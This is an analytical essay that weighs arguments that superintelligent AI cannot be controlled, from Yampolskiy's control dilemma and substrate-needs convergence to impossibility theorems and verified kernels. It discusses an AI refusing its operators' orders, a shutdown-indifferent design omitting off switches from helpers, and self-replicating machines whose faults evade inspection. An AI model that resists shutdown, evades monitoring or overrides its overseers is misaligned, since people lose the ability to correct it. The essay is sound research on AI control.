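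Yampolskiy describes implicit and aligned control as "just intermediates" that trade control against safety and guarantee neither, but he doesn't offer a separate proof about them. When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the paper on LessWrong, a reader objected that it discussed two extremes of "a multidimensional space" without supporting the claim that nothing else in that space could work. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary featured some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

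The first objection is correct, as two numerical examples show. Let *t* be the share of decisions that the machine makes, from 0 under explicit control to 1 under delegated control, and let control and safety each have a score from 0 to 1. If control is 1 − *t*² and safety is 1 − (1 − *t*)², then one score is 1 and the other is 0 at each extreme, and both are 0.75 at *t* = 0.5. If control is instead (1 − *t*)² and safety is *t*², the scores at the extremes are the same, but both are 0.25 at *t* = 0.5.

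So even if Yampolskiy were right about both extremes, the types of control between them could be good or bad, depending on how control and safety change between the extremes and how much of each people need. The paper's graph shows control falling and autonomy rising as machines become more capable, but the curves aren't based on measurements.

Real designs also needn't lie on a single line between the extremes. A car could obey "turn left", refuse "drive into that crowd", and respond to "stop here" on a motorway by asking whether to stop on the hard shoulder instead. Its makers could change one of these responses without changing the others.

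Yampolskiy's account of the trade-off is inconsistent. He says that people can give up control for safety, but also that increased autonomy is "synonymous with decreased safety". If autonomy reduced both safety and control, people would have nothing to gain by giving a machine more autonomy. He is clearer in *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a short version of the argument for a general audience, published in Daily Philosophy. There he says that a more capable machine is better able to keep people safe, but that its autonomy brings the risk that it will be unfriendly. On this view, safety depends on the machine's goals and how well it understands people, as well as on who makes the decisions.

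He accepts that it might be worth giving up some of a machine's capability in return for some control, and writes that the resulting system could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". Yet he writes in the paper's conclusion that "no definition of control is both safe and desirable". The two statements are compatible only if "safe" means free of all risk.

Yampolskiy also cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who in 2020 compared several things a machine could be aligned with: people's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their choices reveal, the preferences they would have if better informed, and their well-being. According to Yampolskiy, Gabriel shows that all of these lead to unsafe and undesirable outcomes. For example, a car that followed revealed preferences might take a recovering gambler back to the casino he used to visit every night.

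But Gabriel didn't conclude that alignment is impossible. His list also included moral values, and he recommended combining these elements under principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. The faults of each option on its own don't show that a combination would fail, and they are a reason to look for one.

### Malicious users

Yampolskiy thinks malicious use of AI is particularly hard for his opponents to deal with. He argues that if a machine is safe from control by malicious people, "the rest of us also lose control", and if it isn't, we may lose much more.

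This is a false dilemma, because a machine can respond differently to different people and different requests. A bank vault that opens for two employees with the right keys and stays shut for burglars is still under the employees' control. A superintelligence could also refuse to help anyone design a plague. Everyone would lose that use of it, but they could still use it to design vaccines.

The argument also fits badly with Yampolskiy's main thesis. If no one can control a superintelligence, malicious people can't either, which he mentions as a consolation near the end of the paper. If they can, at least one kind of control is possible. He could answer that malicious people need much less control than everyone else, since someone who wants to cause chaos doesn't mind if the machine causes more than they planned. This is a fair point about destructive people, but not about a dictator who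 wants the machine to keep him in power.

The difficult cases are those where the people in charge of an AI are malicious or someone steals it. Yampolskiy quotes a 2016 argument by Dustin Juliano that even if engineers built an AI and proved it safe, someone could extract the program, remove its safety features and distribute copies that nobody could recall. Juliano presents this as a theorem that controlling every advanced AI in the world is impossible, but it shows only that such control can fail if someone obtains the program and has the hardware to run it. How likely that is depends on security and law.

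Yampolskiy concludes that we can't solve AI safety without first solving "human safety". That sets the standard too high. Governments haven't made people harmless, but they have made it hard for any one person to launch a nuclear missile, partly by requiring two people to act together. Similar rules for a superintelligence would protect against a single malicious user, though not against a group that controlled all the keys.

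### When deference and protection conflict

A real dilemma remains. In *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a later book, Yampolskiy describes a person who gives a value-aligned AI an order and gets "no" for an answer, because the AI is trying to do what the person actually wants. The argument behind this example doesn't need a paradox:

1. People will sometimes give orders that would seriously harm them.
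2. A machine that carries out such an order doesn't protect them.
3. A machine that refuses doesn't defer to them.
4. So no machine can always defer to people and always protect them.

This argument is sound, and it applies to machines of any intelligence. How much it matters depends on how often such orders occur and what else the machine can do. Often it can warn people, ask what they meant or wait for them to reconsider. People can also give orders about their later orders. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release when he hears the Sirens. When the crew refuse his later order, they protect him and still obey his earlier one. Similarly, a sober driver could tell a car not to let him take the wheel when he is drunk. The car would still have to judge whether he was drunk, so he would give up some control, but he would choose how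 much.

Superintelligence makes the conflict between safety and control worse, because the machine would notice dangers that people couldn't see. Suppose it refuses to build a dam because it predicts a collapse in eighty years, for reasons no engineer can follow. People may cause a disaster if they overrule it, but if they always defer to it, they lose the final say, even if each decision to defer is sensible. They also can't easily tell whether the machine is protecting them or refusing for some other reason.

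One partial solution is to let people stop the machine whenever they like, but allow it to refuse other orders. The machine could then refuse to build the dam but couldn't build anything that people had forbidden. This works well when doing nothing is safe, but less well for a robot surgeon halfway through a heart operation or a car in the middle of a motorway.

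## Would self-maintaining machines escape control in the long run?

A machine that lets people stop it today might not do so in two hundred years, after it has built new chips to replace worn-out ones and kept learning. Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, argues that such changes would eventually make any self-sufficient AI deadly to people, even if its makers had given it good goals. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, calls lasting alignment from outside "strictly impossible".

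Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, presented the argument on LessWrong and the EA Forum under the name substrate-needs convergence. A system's substrate is the material it is made of, such as silicon and metal for a computer or living tissue for a person. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts on the theory, nobody could build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life, even in principle.

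### Evolution among machine parts

By general AI, Landry and Ellen mean machinery that learns and that runs, repairs and replaces itself without human help. It would include the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that supply the computers. Will Petillo, who hosts meetings for the campaign group PauseAI, set out the argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, and Ellen checked the summary. It shortens to five:

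1. A self-sufficient population of machines constantly replaces and changes its parts.
2. Parts that happen to preserve and spread themselves become more common, whatever anyone intended.
3. The conditions that suit those parts differ from the conditions people need.
4. No control system can detect and correct all the effects that matter.
5. So conditions on Earth drift until people can't live there.

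Line 1 follows from the definition and the fact that hardware wears out. Line 2 is close to pure logic. If parts pass on their differences, and some differences lead to more copies, those differences will spread unless something removes them. But whether such parts would arise and whether anything would remove those differences are empirical questions. Line 3 is also empirical.

If line 4 means that some effects will always escape control, it is surely true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because those effects might be harmless. Petillo's stronger version is that the control a superintelligence needs to preserve its goals is "strictly greater than the maximum degree of control available" to any system. That would support the conclusion, but Petillo omits the proof from the post and aims only to show that the argument is plausible. In the discussion below the post, Ellen agreed with critics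 that this step is the crux. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, the reply was a plea for patience with an unfamiliar kind of reasoning.

### No plan required

A better-known argument, instrumental convergence, holds that a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed*, Ellen contrasts this argument about the machine's plans with substrate-needs convergence, which is caused by selection from outside and does not require any part of the machine to have the result as a goal.

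Suppose the software at one chip factory learns a setting that makes chips last longer but leaks more solvent into a river. The leak was not a goal of the software or of any person. But the factory now has more working machines, so it builds more factories, which use the same setting and leak solvent too.

Ellen compares this with *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A cat eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces inside the cat. The rat's far greater intelligence doesn't protect it. Ellen points out that the comparison is flawed because the new machine parts might help the rest of the machine instead of harming it. In evolutionary terms, people who restrained the machine for their own benefit would then be the parasites. Selection would tend to remove their safeguards, which would be like an immune system that attacks useful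 gut bacteria.

Landry estimates that this process would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen argues that it could be much faster than biological evolution because machines would start with working parts, copy software almost instantly and build new hardware within days or months. But the post contains no calculation that leads to the 500-year figure.

### Do machines need a dead planet?

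Ellen argues that machines and people need different conditions, because people have to stay near room temperature while solid hardware can withstand much greater heat, cold and pressure. But a machine that can work at 80°C doesn't necessarily need to, and most computers work well in an office. As Petillo notes, making chips takes extreme heat and poisonous chemicals, but factories keep these inside furnaces and pipes while people work nearby.

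A better reason for concern is that machines wouldn't need to keep the planet habitable. In *Lenses of Control*, a follow-up to the nine-step summary, Petillo considers the objection that the argument would also doom humanity without AI, since people change the world in ways they don't foresee. He replies that people depend on the biosphere, so damaging it eventually gives them a reason to stop. A self-sufficient machine could poison every river without losing anything it needed. His reply shows that one safeguard would be missing, but not that every other safeguard would fail.

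Critics on LessWrong suggested that an aligned superintelligence could put most of its infrastructure on uninhabited planets. There would be plenty of room and energy, since the Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. *The Robot, the Puppet Master, and the Psychohistorian*, another post in the series, traces the appeal of this idea to picturing the AI as one very smart robot.

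Ellen, who thinks of the machines as a population, replied that expecting them to leave is like expecting an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. Some machines might go, but those that stayed would save the resources needed for the journey and could multiply here. This is a good reply to the idea that the machines would leave by choice. It doesn't rule out a superintelligence that kept the Earth clear of other machines, unless such enforcement must fail, and whether it must is again the disputed step.

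Another suggestion was that an aligned AI could move to biological hardware, which would need much the same conditions as people. Ellen answered that a system built entirely like living tissue would no longer be artificial, and that if it had standardised parts the argument would still apply. The first half of this answer defends the theory by narrowing what it covers. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for cultured brain tissue, so there could be a superintelligence to which the theory doesn't apply.

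### The perpetual-motion comparison

Ellen suggests that safe general AI could be "the perpetual motion machine of our time". Inventors spent centuries adjusting the wheels and weights of such machines, but none of their designs could have worked. Ellen asks how testing one supposedly safe AI after another would be any different.

The proof that no arrangement of gears will run forever rests on the conservation of energy, a law that covers every machine and that physicists have tested in many experiments. Landry and Ellen need an equally general law about control. The disputed step is their candidate, but no one has yet derived or tested it, so the comparison with perpetual motion describes what they hope to show.

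Petillo supports the step with an analogy. The molecules in a box of gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so we can predict the pressure. When three bodies orbit one another in space, small errors in a forecast of their motion can grow until the forecast is useless. He thinks a superintelligence's effects on the world would be more like the motion of the three bodies.

That may be true of forecasts, but control can work without long ones. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits a point where the combined gravity of the Sun and the Earth makes small errors in its course grow. Its operators keep it there by checking its position and making small corrections every few weeks. If an error doubles every minute and a controller checks every six seconds, the error grows by only about 7% between checks.

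Frequent checks help only if the controller measures the right thing, and Ellen expects many harmful effects to be too subtle or too scattered to detect. But a controller doesn't need to trace every effect of every part. As with Ashby's law, it only has to hold steady the conditions that matter, such as the air, water, food and temperature that people need. Nobody foresaw the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but scientists reported it in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible, which they could do because people still controlled the factories.

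### How much repair is enough?

The most important objection is that selection requires variation, and a machine that copied itself accurately enough and corrected its errors would produce little or no variation.

As a simple model, suppose a million machines of one kind each build a replacement every month. One new machine in a million has a fault that makes it build two successors instead of one. Inspectors find and scrap a share *d* of the faulty machines each month, so the number of machines descended from an earlier fault is multiplied by 2(1 − *d*) each month.

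If the inspectors catch 90% of faulty machines, this factor is 0.2, and each line of faulty machines soon dies out. New faults still appear about once a month, but the number of faulty machines left after inspection averages only one-eighth. If the inspectors catch only 40%, the factor is 1.2, and a line that survives its first few months will then grow to a million machines in a little over six years.

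More generally, suppose a faulty machine leaves 1 + *s* copies for every one that a normal machine leaves, and inspectors catch a fraction *d* of the faulty machines in each generation. The faulty line shrinks on average when (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) is less than 1, which means *d* must be greater than *s*/(1 + *s*).

| Copies per normal copy | Share the inspectors must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% |
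| 1.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |

The rate of copying errors determines how often faults appear, but whether they spread depends on how fast they multiply and what share of them inspectors catch. Without inspection, a fault with a 1% reproductive advantage could go from one machine in a billion to about half of them in roughly 2,080 generations. At one generation a month, that takes about 170 years, so Landry's 500 years isn't absurd. But inspectors who caught 2% of the faulty machines each month would stop the spread.

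In the model, every fault is equally easy to catch. Ellen argues that error correction removes the faults it can detect and leaves the others to multiply, so it selects for faults that escape detection. If one fault in a thousand were invisible to the inspectors, an invisible fault would appear about once every 83 years in the example, and catching more of the visible faults wouldn't stop it from spreading.

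### What a checksum can't check

Whether inspectors find a fault depends on how they look for it. A virus scanner looks for signs of known viruses, so it can miss a new one. A checksum is a short number computed from a whole file, and comparing it with the original's checksum reveals almost any change, harmful or not. With a good 256-bit checksum, a random change has about one chance in 10^77 of going unnoticed. Even if a machine made 10^20 damaged copies every second for a trillion years, the chance that any would pass is less than one in 10^37.

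One critic of Ellen's post proposed a large population of identical AIs that continually check one another's entire software and switch off any copy that has changed. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* calls error correction "perhaps the single most important idea in computer science", because without it a computer built from imperfect physical parts couldn't reliably store a 0 or 1. The post predicts that superintelligent AIs a thousand years from now will associate ideas in stranger ways than we do, but that their typos won't be any stranger than ours.

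Ellen accepts that this works for bits but argues that it doesn't carry over to higher levels, where an error might be a neural network's false belief or an unexpected interaction between two factories. This is true of checksums, which can show that a program is the one its makers approved, but not that they were right to approve it. A machine that learns also has to change some of its software, so a rule that rejected every change would stop it from learning.

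The machine could keep its goals and inspection rules fixed, protect them with checksums, and use them to judge everything it learned. Random copying errors would then almost never alter the goals. But the inspectors would still have to recognise which new skills and factory designs were dangerous, and verifying a system that modifies itself can be very hard. In the model, the share of dangerous changes they would catch is an empirical quantity that nobody has measured for a superintelligence, and Landry and Ellen haven't shown that it must be too low.

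### A machine that polices itself

A superintelligence that cared about people would want to catch dangerous variants, and would be better at it than human inspectors. In the discussion of Petillo's summary, Landry's side replied that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove, that the machine is aligned and stays that way. That reply is unfair to the critics, because the theory is supposed to hold even for a machine that starts out aligned, so they can fairly start with one and ask what it would do.

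Petillo compares the problem to cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that begin to multiply out of control, but some escape and kill the body. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would do better because it is intelligent or worse because it is so large and complex. *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies* gives the formula *y* = *x*^*a* − *x*^*b*, where *y* is the effect of AI on the world, *x* is its capability, *a* is how fast the power to control it grows and *b* is how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the effect is slightly positive at *x* = 0.5, zero at 1 and −4 at 2, so a good record with weak machines would be misleading. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, the signs are reversed. The formula expresses the disagreement clearly, but it is not evidence that *b* is larger.

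Biology provides a little evidence that control can keep up. Elephants seem to die of cancer less often than people do, even though they have dozens of times as many cells that could become cancerous and can live for sixty years or more. They have extra copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying. Ellen could reply that evolution gave elephants this protection because it helped them have calves, whereas protecting people wouldn't help machines multiply. The machines' makers would have to supply the protection, and it would have to withstand selection against it.

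Another reader pointed out that people already run complicated systems with very few failures, because they use backups and catch small errors before they grow. The reply was about a panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, although two earlier crashes had led to closer supervision of the company. The example shows that more supervision doesn't prevent every failure, but it doesn't show that failures must accumulate. After the accident, regulators grounded similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them.

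Finally, an aligned superintelligence that found the theory convincing could shut itself down. Ellen thought it reckless to stake all life on a machine built under commercial pressure doing this. Petillo thinks the timing matters. A machine still inside a laboratory could persuade its operators not to build anything like it. If it had already spread around the world and some of its parts had begun to resist control, a shutdown order would remove the obedient parts first and leave the others with less competition.

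## Do impossibility results from other fields add up to a proof?

The dilemma about types of control takes up a small part of Yampolskiy's 2022 paper. Most of the rest collects limits that other people have found, under thirteen headings ranging from control theory and voting to astronomy, and fifteen more from AI safety research. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence would require solving several problems that have no solution, so anyone who managed it would show that "multiple established results are wrong". He thinks one such argument would be enough, and offers many in case some fail.

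### The same problem in both premises

The argument has this form:

1. Any solution to the control problem would also solve problem S.
2. Problem S has no solution.
3. So the control problem has no solution.

This argument is valid, and computer scientists use the same form to prove that a problem is undecidable. But S has to be the same problem in both premises. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straight edge can divide every angle into three equal parts, but a carpenter can still divide a corner into three equal angles. If the corner is a right angle, a compass and straight edge are enough. For other corners, a protractor is accurate enough for carpentry, and a method attributed to Archimedes gives an exact answer with a marked ruler.

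Line 1 can fail in the same ways. The makers of a machine may need to solve S only approximately or in some cases, or they may have methods the theorem doesn't cover. Yampolskiy himself quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who complained that impossibility proofs are often careless about which methods they cover. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that its result no longer holds when the theorems' assumptions fail, for example when the pieces of knowledge a model combines already agree.

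Yampolskiy accepts that researchers could in theory avoid Rice's theorem by designing a particular machine instead of checking an arbitrary one, but he thinks they probably won't. A top AI conference may attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100, so he puts the share of researchers who care about safety at 1%. Even if those researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. He concludes that there is a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

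Workshop attendance is weak evidence about who will build such a machine, and a company that neglected safety would still produce one particular program. The reply also abandons the claim that control is impossible, because if no controllable superintelligence can exist, as Yampolskiy concludes, it doesn't matter who builds the first one.

### A vote that goes in a circle

People want different things, so a machine that served everyone would need some way to combine their preferences. Suppose three ministers each rank four projects for a superintelligence:

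| Minister | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medicine | Energy | Housing | Lethal virus |
| 2 | Energy | Housing | Medicine | Lethal virus |
| 3 | Housing | Medicine | Energy | Lethal virus |

Medicine beats energy by two votes to one, and energy beats housing by two to one. But housing beats medicine by two to one, so the majority's preferences go in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

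In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting methods have similar trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that we might want a method to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: it works for every combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
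- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose preferences the group always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

People most need the machine to reject the virus, and the theorem doesn't prevent that. Majority voting breaks the second condition because it can't rank medicine, energy and housing against each other, but it puts the virus below all three, each time by three votes to none. It would still do so in a larger electorate if one voter in a thousand wanted the virus. The ministers could draw lots to choose among the other three projects.

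A machine would need a complete ranking only if it had to find the best outcome for humanity as a whole. Even then, its makers could ask people to grade the options instead of just ranking them, which the encyclopedia describes as one way around the theorem. Peter Eckersley, whose paper on such theorems Yampolskiy quotes, drew a lesson about design in his subtitle, "or why your AGI should not have a utility function". A utility function gives each outcome a single score.

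People can also disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. Some would see humans merging with machines as progress, and others would see it as the end of humanity. Voting might not settle this to anyone's satisfaction, but the reason would be the disagreement itself, not Arrow's theorem.

### Safe programs without proofs

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system F that includes a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements in its language neither provable nor disprovable. (A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.)

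The halting problem gives a proof of a closely related fact, that some true statements have no proof in F. If F proved every true statement of the form "program P never halts", we could solve the halting problem by running each program while listing the proofs in F, much as in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. F can't prove that a program never halts if it does halt, because F can also prove that it halts, and F is consistent. So there is a program that never halts, although F can't prove it. If that program does harm only when it halts, it is safe, but F can't prove that it is safe.

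The program people want to run need not be like this. For example, a pump that gives a patient a painkiller could calculate a dose by any method, however complicated, and then deliver either that dose or 10 milligrams, whichever is smaller. The proof that no delivered dose exceeds 10 milligrams takes one line, and it holds even if the calculation depends on a statement that can't be proved or disproved in F. The makers would also have to limit how often the pump runs, and that limit is no harder to prove.

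A statement that can't be proved in one system of axioms may have a proof in another. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that certain sequences of whole numbers, many of which grow enormously at first, always end at zero. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the usual axioms of arithmetic can't prove this, but the stronger axioms that most mathematicians use can.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. People who rely on a proof in F therefore need some other reason to trust F. This leaves room for doubt about any proof that an AI is safe, but it is no reason to think that the AI is unsafe.

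### Five explanations of a lost game

A machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on an obstacle to this, which is that people's actions don't always achieve what they want. When two people play chess, for example, one of them usually loses without meaning to.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this obstacle in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This is true because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function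 is.

Suppose that Ann always chooses the same move in the same position, and often loses. Here are five explanations of her play:

| What Ann wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, with some oversights |
| To lose | The same way, but aiming for the opposite of what she wants |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | As badly as possible |
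| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores what she wants |

All five explanations predict the same move in every position, so watching more games won't show which is right. A machine that picked the wrong one might try to help her lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would probably not lead to the sensible one, although they don't prove this. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates an explanation. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, since it only reverses both the goal and the planner. The last three need little more than a description of Ann's moves, and no explanation can be much simpler than that, because each one has to generate those moves. The sensible explanation also has to separate her aims from her mistakes, which is why they think it is probably more complex.

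They conclude that the machine needs what they call normative assumptions about people's goals or planning, which observation alone can't supply. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the possibility that Ann wants to lose but chooses moves that work against her goal, though not the possibility that she wants to make exactly the moves she makes. The machine therefore also needs an assumption about her goals, such as that she cares only about how the game ends. Systematic mistakes are another problem. If Ann falls for the same trap in every game, a machine that allows only for random errors may infer that she likes it. Some researchers therefore build particular biases into the machine's model of people, such as giving too much weight to the near future.

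The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour alone. A machine built to learn values therefore also needs assumptions, and a wrong one could make it confidently harmful. But Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People often agree about one another's aims, and the two take this as evidence that people already share such assumptions. Yampolskiy quotes their statement that extra assumptions are necessary, yet still counts the result as evidence that AI is uncontrollable. He would also need to show that nobody can supply good enough assumptions, or that people can't control a machine that hasn't learned what they want.

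### Forty-four results

The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy is a more careful collection than the 2022 paper. It sorts its results into five classes:

| Class | Source of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Proof can't settle every question | Gödel's theorems |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Preferences and behaviour |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many hypotheses | "No free lunch" theorems |
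| Trade-offs | Desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem |
| Intractability | The computation takes too long | Some approaches to machine ethics |

According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. In such a world, seeing a million 1s in a row would not help you predict the next digit. Learning works in practice because real problems have more structure.

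The survey's main table has 44 entries. It marks 31 as proved, five as having non-rigorous proofs, and seven as unproven. The remaining entry, incomprehensibility, is split because it includes Charlesworth's theorem, which counts as proved.

Many of the 31 proved results, including those of Arrow and Gödel, are not about AI. One isn't an impossibility result, since it describes cases where the "no free lunch" theorems don't hold. The five with loose proofs are all about artificial agents, and one of them is the claim that AI is uncontrollable. Three others are new in the survey, including the claim that if someone accidentally copies a self-interested machine, neither copy can perfectly control the other.

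Brcic and Yampolskiy also flag assumptions that limit the results. They list the law of requisite variety as proved under perfect information and infinite speed, and the impossibility of unambiguous communication under strict assumptions. They class the claim that people can't interrupt an intelligent machine as unproven because it holds only under limited assumptions. They conclude that nobody can ever prove a machine 100% safe, partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable".

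### Five constraints and three claims

Haider combines five constraints to argue that complete control of an AI is impossible. Complete control here means fully predicting the AI's actions and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. By this definition, a single unpredicted action would make control incomplete, even if the action were harmless.

Haider's first constraint, incompleteness, relies on comparing the order "Disobey this order" to Gödel's unprovable sentence. Gödel's sentence amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence", where F is a formal system. Unlike the order, it doesn't lead to a contradiction. If F is consistent, the sentence is true and F can't prove it. Two other constraints come from Löb's theorem and the halting problem. Another, indeterminacy, draws on the anticodifiability thesis about moral rules, which Haider illustrates with a car that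 can avoid pedestrians only by hitting a barrier.

The remaining constraint, incorrigibility, draws on a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues about machines that accept shutdown. One design they studied makes a machine indifferent to whether people shut it down. If such a machine builds a helper, and giving the helper an off switch takes slightly more effort, the machine leaves the switch out because it gains nothing from it. This is a serious fault in the design, but it doesn't show that every design has a similar one.

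Haider recommends giving up on perfect containment and putting computing power, time and money into detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour, with human oversight and runtime monitoring. The advice is sensible even if the impossibility argument fails, and it assumes that imperfect control is possible and worth having.

In November 2026, Großmann argued that alignment is not well defined, solvable or sufficient. He says it isn't well defined because people's values conflict and change, and AI itself may change them. By "not solvable" he means that nobody can guarantee alignment in general under open-ended conditions. He accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, so his title overstates his argument.

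Großmann argues that alignment isn't sufficient because machines that each do what their makers intend can still cause harm together or through the institutions that use them. One of his examples is predictive policing. Suppose a city's north and south districts have equal crime, but police record crime only where they patrol, and software sends them to the district with more recorded crime. If the first patrol happens to go north, the records will show crime only there, and every later patrol will go north too. The city ends up with a bad policy even though the software followed its instructions. This is a good reason not to rely on alignment alone, and Großmann wants society to invest in resilience now instead of waiting for alignment to be solved. But it doesn't show that the software is beyond control, because the city could stop using it.

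### Do inconclusive arguments add up?

Even if no argument under Yampolskiy's 28 headings is conclusive alone, together they might be persuasive, depending on how independent they are. If each heading contained an argument with an independent 10% chance of being a sound proof, the chance that at least one was sound would be 1 − 0.9^28, or about 95%. But if all 28 arguments depended on one premise that had a 10% chance of being true, that chance would be at most 10%, however many arguments there were.

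Most of the arguments have the same kind of gap, though they don't all share a premise. They replace what control requires with something harder. Gödel's theorem rules out a system that proves every true statement, Arrow's rules out a method that gives a complete ranking for every set of preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann's rules out relying on behaviour as the only evidence. Adding more theorems of this kind does not close the gap. *Why They Disagree* records another of Yampolskiy's premises, that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code outside itself. If true, this would be a practical problem for anyone inspecting the system, but he uses it to argue that no guarantee about the system can last.

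*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) shows how easily one claim can look like many. It announces a "Universal Impossibility Cascade" that leaves "no computational escape routes", and it rejects several approaches to AI safety. It rejects two of them, training a model on written principles and having AIs debate each other, for the same reason, which is that both require universal approximation. A class of systems has this property if its members can approximate any function as closely as we like. But such a class includes systems that compute harmless functions, so the paper would need a further argument that the particular system people train must be dangerous.

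Separate impossibility results could still add up to a proof if together they ruled out every method of control. To show that they do, Yampolskiy would need a complete list of the ways to control a machine, and nobody has one. Even if the results ruled out every known method, one that nobody has thought of might still work.

A more promising version of the cumulative argument is that getting round all of these theorems might leave a superintelligence too limited to be worth building. Its makers might restrict its design so that they could verify it, do without a complete ranking of outcomes, and build in assumptions about what people want. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and none of the survey's 44 entries is about how large the drawbacks would be in combination.

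## Do these arguments prove too much?

We can test an impossibility argument by keeping its form, changing its subject, and seeing whether it now leads to something we know is false. If it does, the argument proves too much. This test is quicker than finding the gap in the argument, which can take a lot of work.

The classic example is from the eleventh century, when Anselm of Canterbury argued that God, the greatest conceivable being, must exist, because a being that existed only in people's minds would be less great than one that really existed. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of the greatest conceivable island. There is no such island, so something is wrong with the reasoning, but Gaunilo's reply doesn't show which step, and philosophers still disagree about that. To rescue the argument, a defender has to find a premise that is true of God but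 false of islands.

### Phones, butlers and surgeons

The table applies the same test to four of the arguments about superintelligence.

| Argument | New subject | What would follow | What we know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting problem | A program that prints one line and stops | Nobody can tell what it will do | Anyone who reads it can |
| Halting problem | The software on a phone | Nobody can use a phone safely | People do so every day |
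| Halting problem | A person with pencil and paper | Nobody can confine a person | Prisons confine people |
| Prediction | A chess engine on a laptop | Nobody can control the engine | Anyone can switch it off |
| "Disobey!" | A butler | No employer controls a butler | The butler still brings the tea |
| Matching intelligence | A surgeon cleverer than the hospital's manager | The manager can't limit what the surgeon does | The manager can close the operating theatre |

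The printing program, which comes from CSER, is the easiest case for a defender to dismiss, because Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal Turing machine, and a program that prints one line can't. But people can, and their paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, since they have reasons for what they do.

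Deep Blue is a real example of such a chess engine. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but as the online entry *Vingean reflection* points out, they had studied how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win.

The surgeon example counts against the general rule that only an equal or greater intelligence can limit an agent. Rudnick gave up that rule and kept only the version about superintelligences. The example doesn't refute that version, but it is another reason to doubt it.

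A defender could also accept some of the conclusions in a weaker form, that nobody can guarantee control. Prisoners sometimes escape, butlers sometimes steal, and nobody can guarantee that a phone will never contribute to a disaster. So the table counts against the claim that control is impossible, but not against this weaker claim. Refuting the weaker claim for machines that can run any program would require an example of such a machine that does come with a guarantee.

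### A kernel that runs anything

An operating system's kernel controls the computer's memory and processor and determines what every other program can access. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, describes a small kernel of that name whose developers have proved that it works. The first proof, finished in 2009, covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. It was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of code it covered, and would have filled roughly 3,500 pages. People wrote it by hand, and a computer checked it. According to Heiser, this took 11 person-years, not counting work on tools that other projects could reuse. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

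The proofs show that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification requires. For some types of processor, they also show that the kernel stops programs from changing one another's data or learning one another's secrets without permission.

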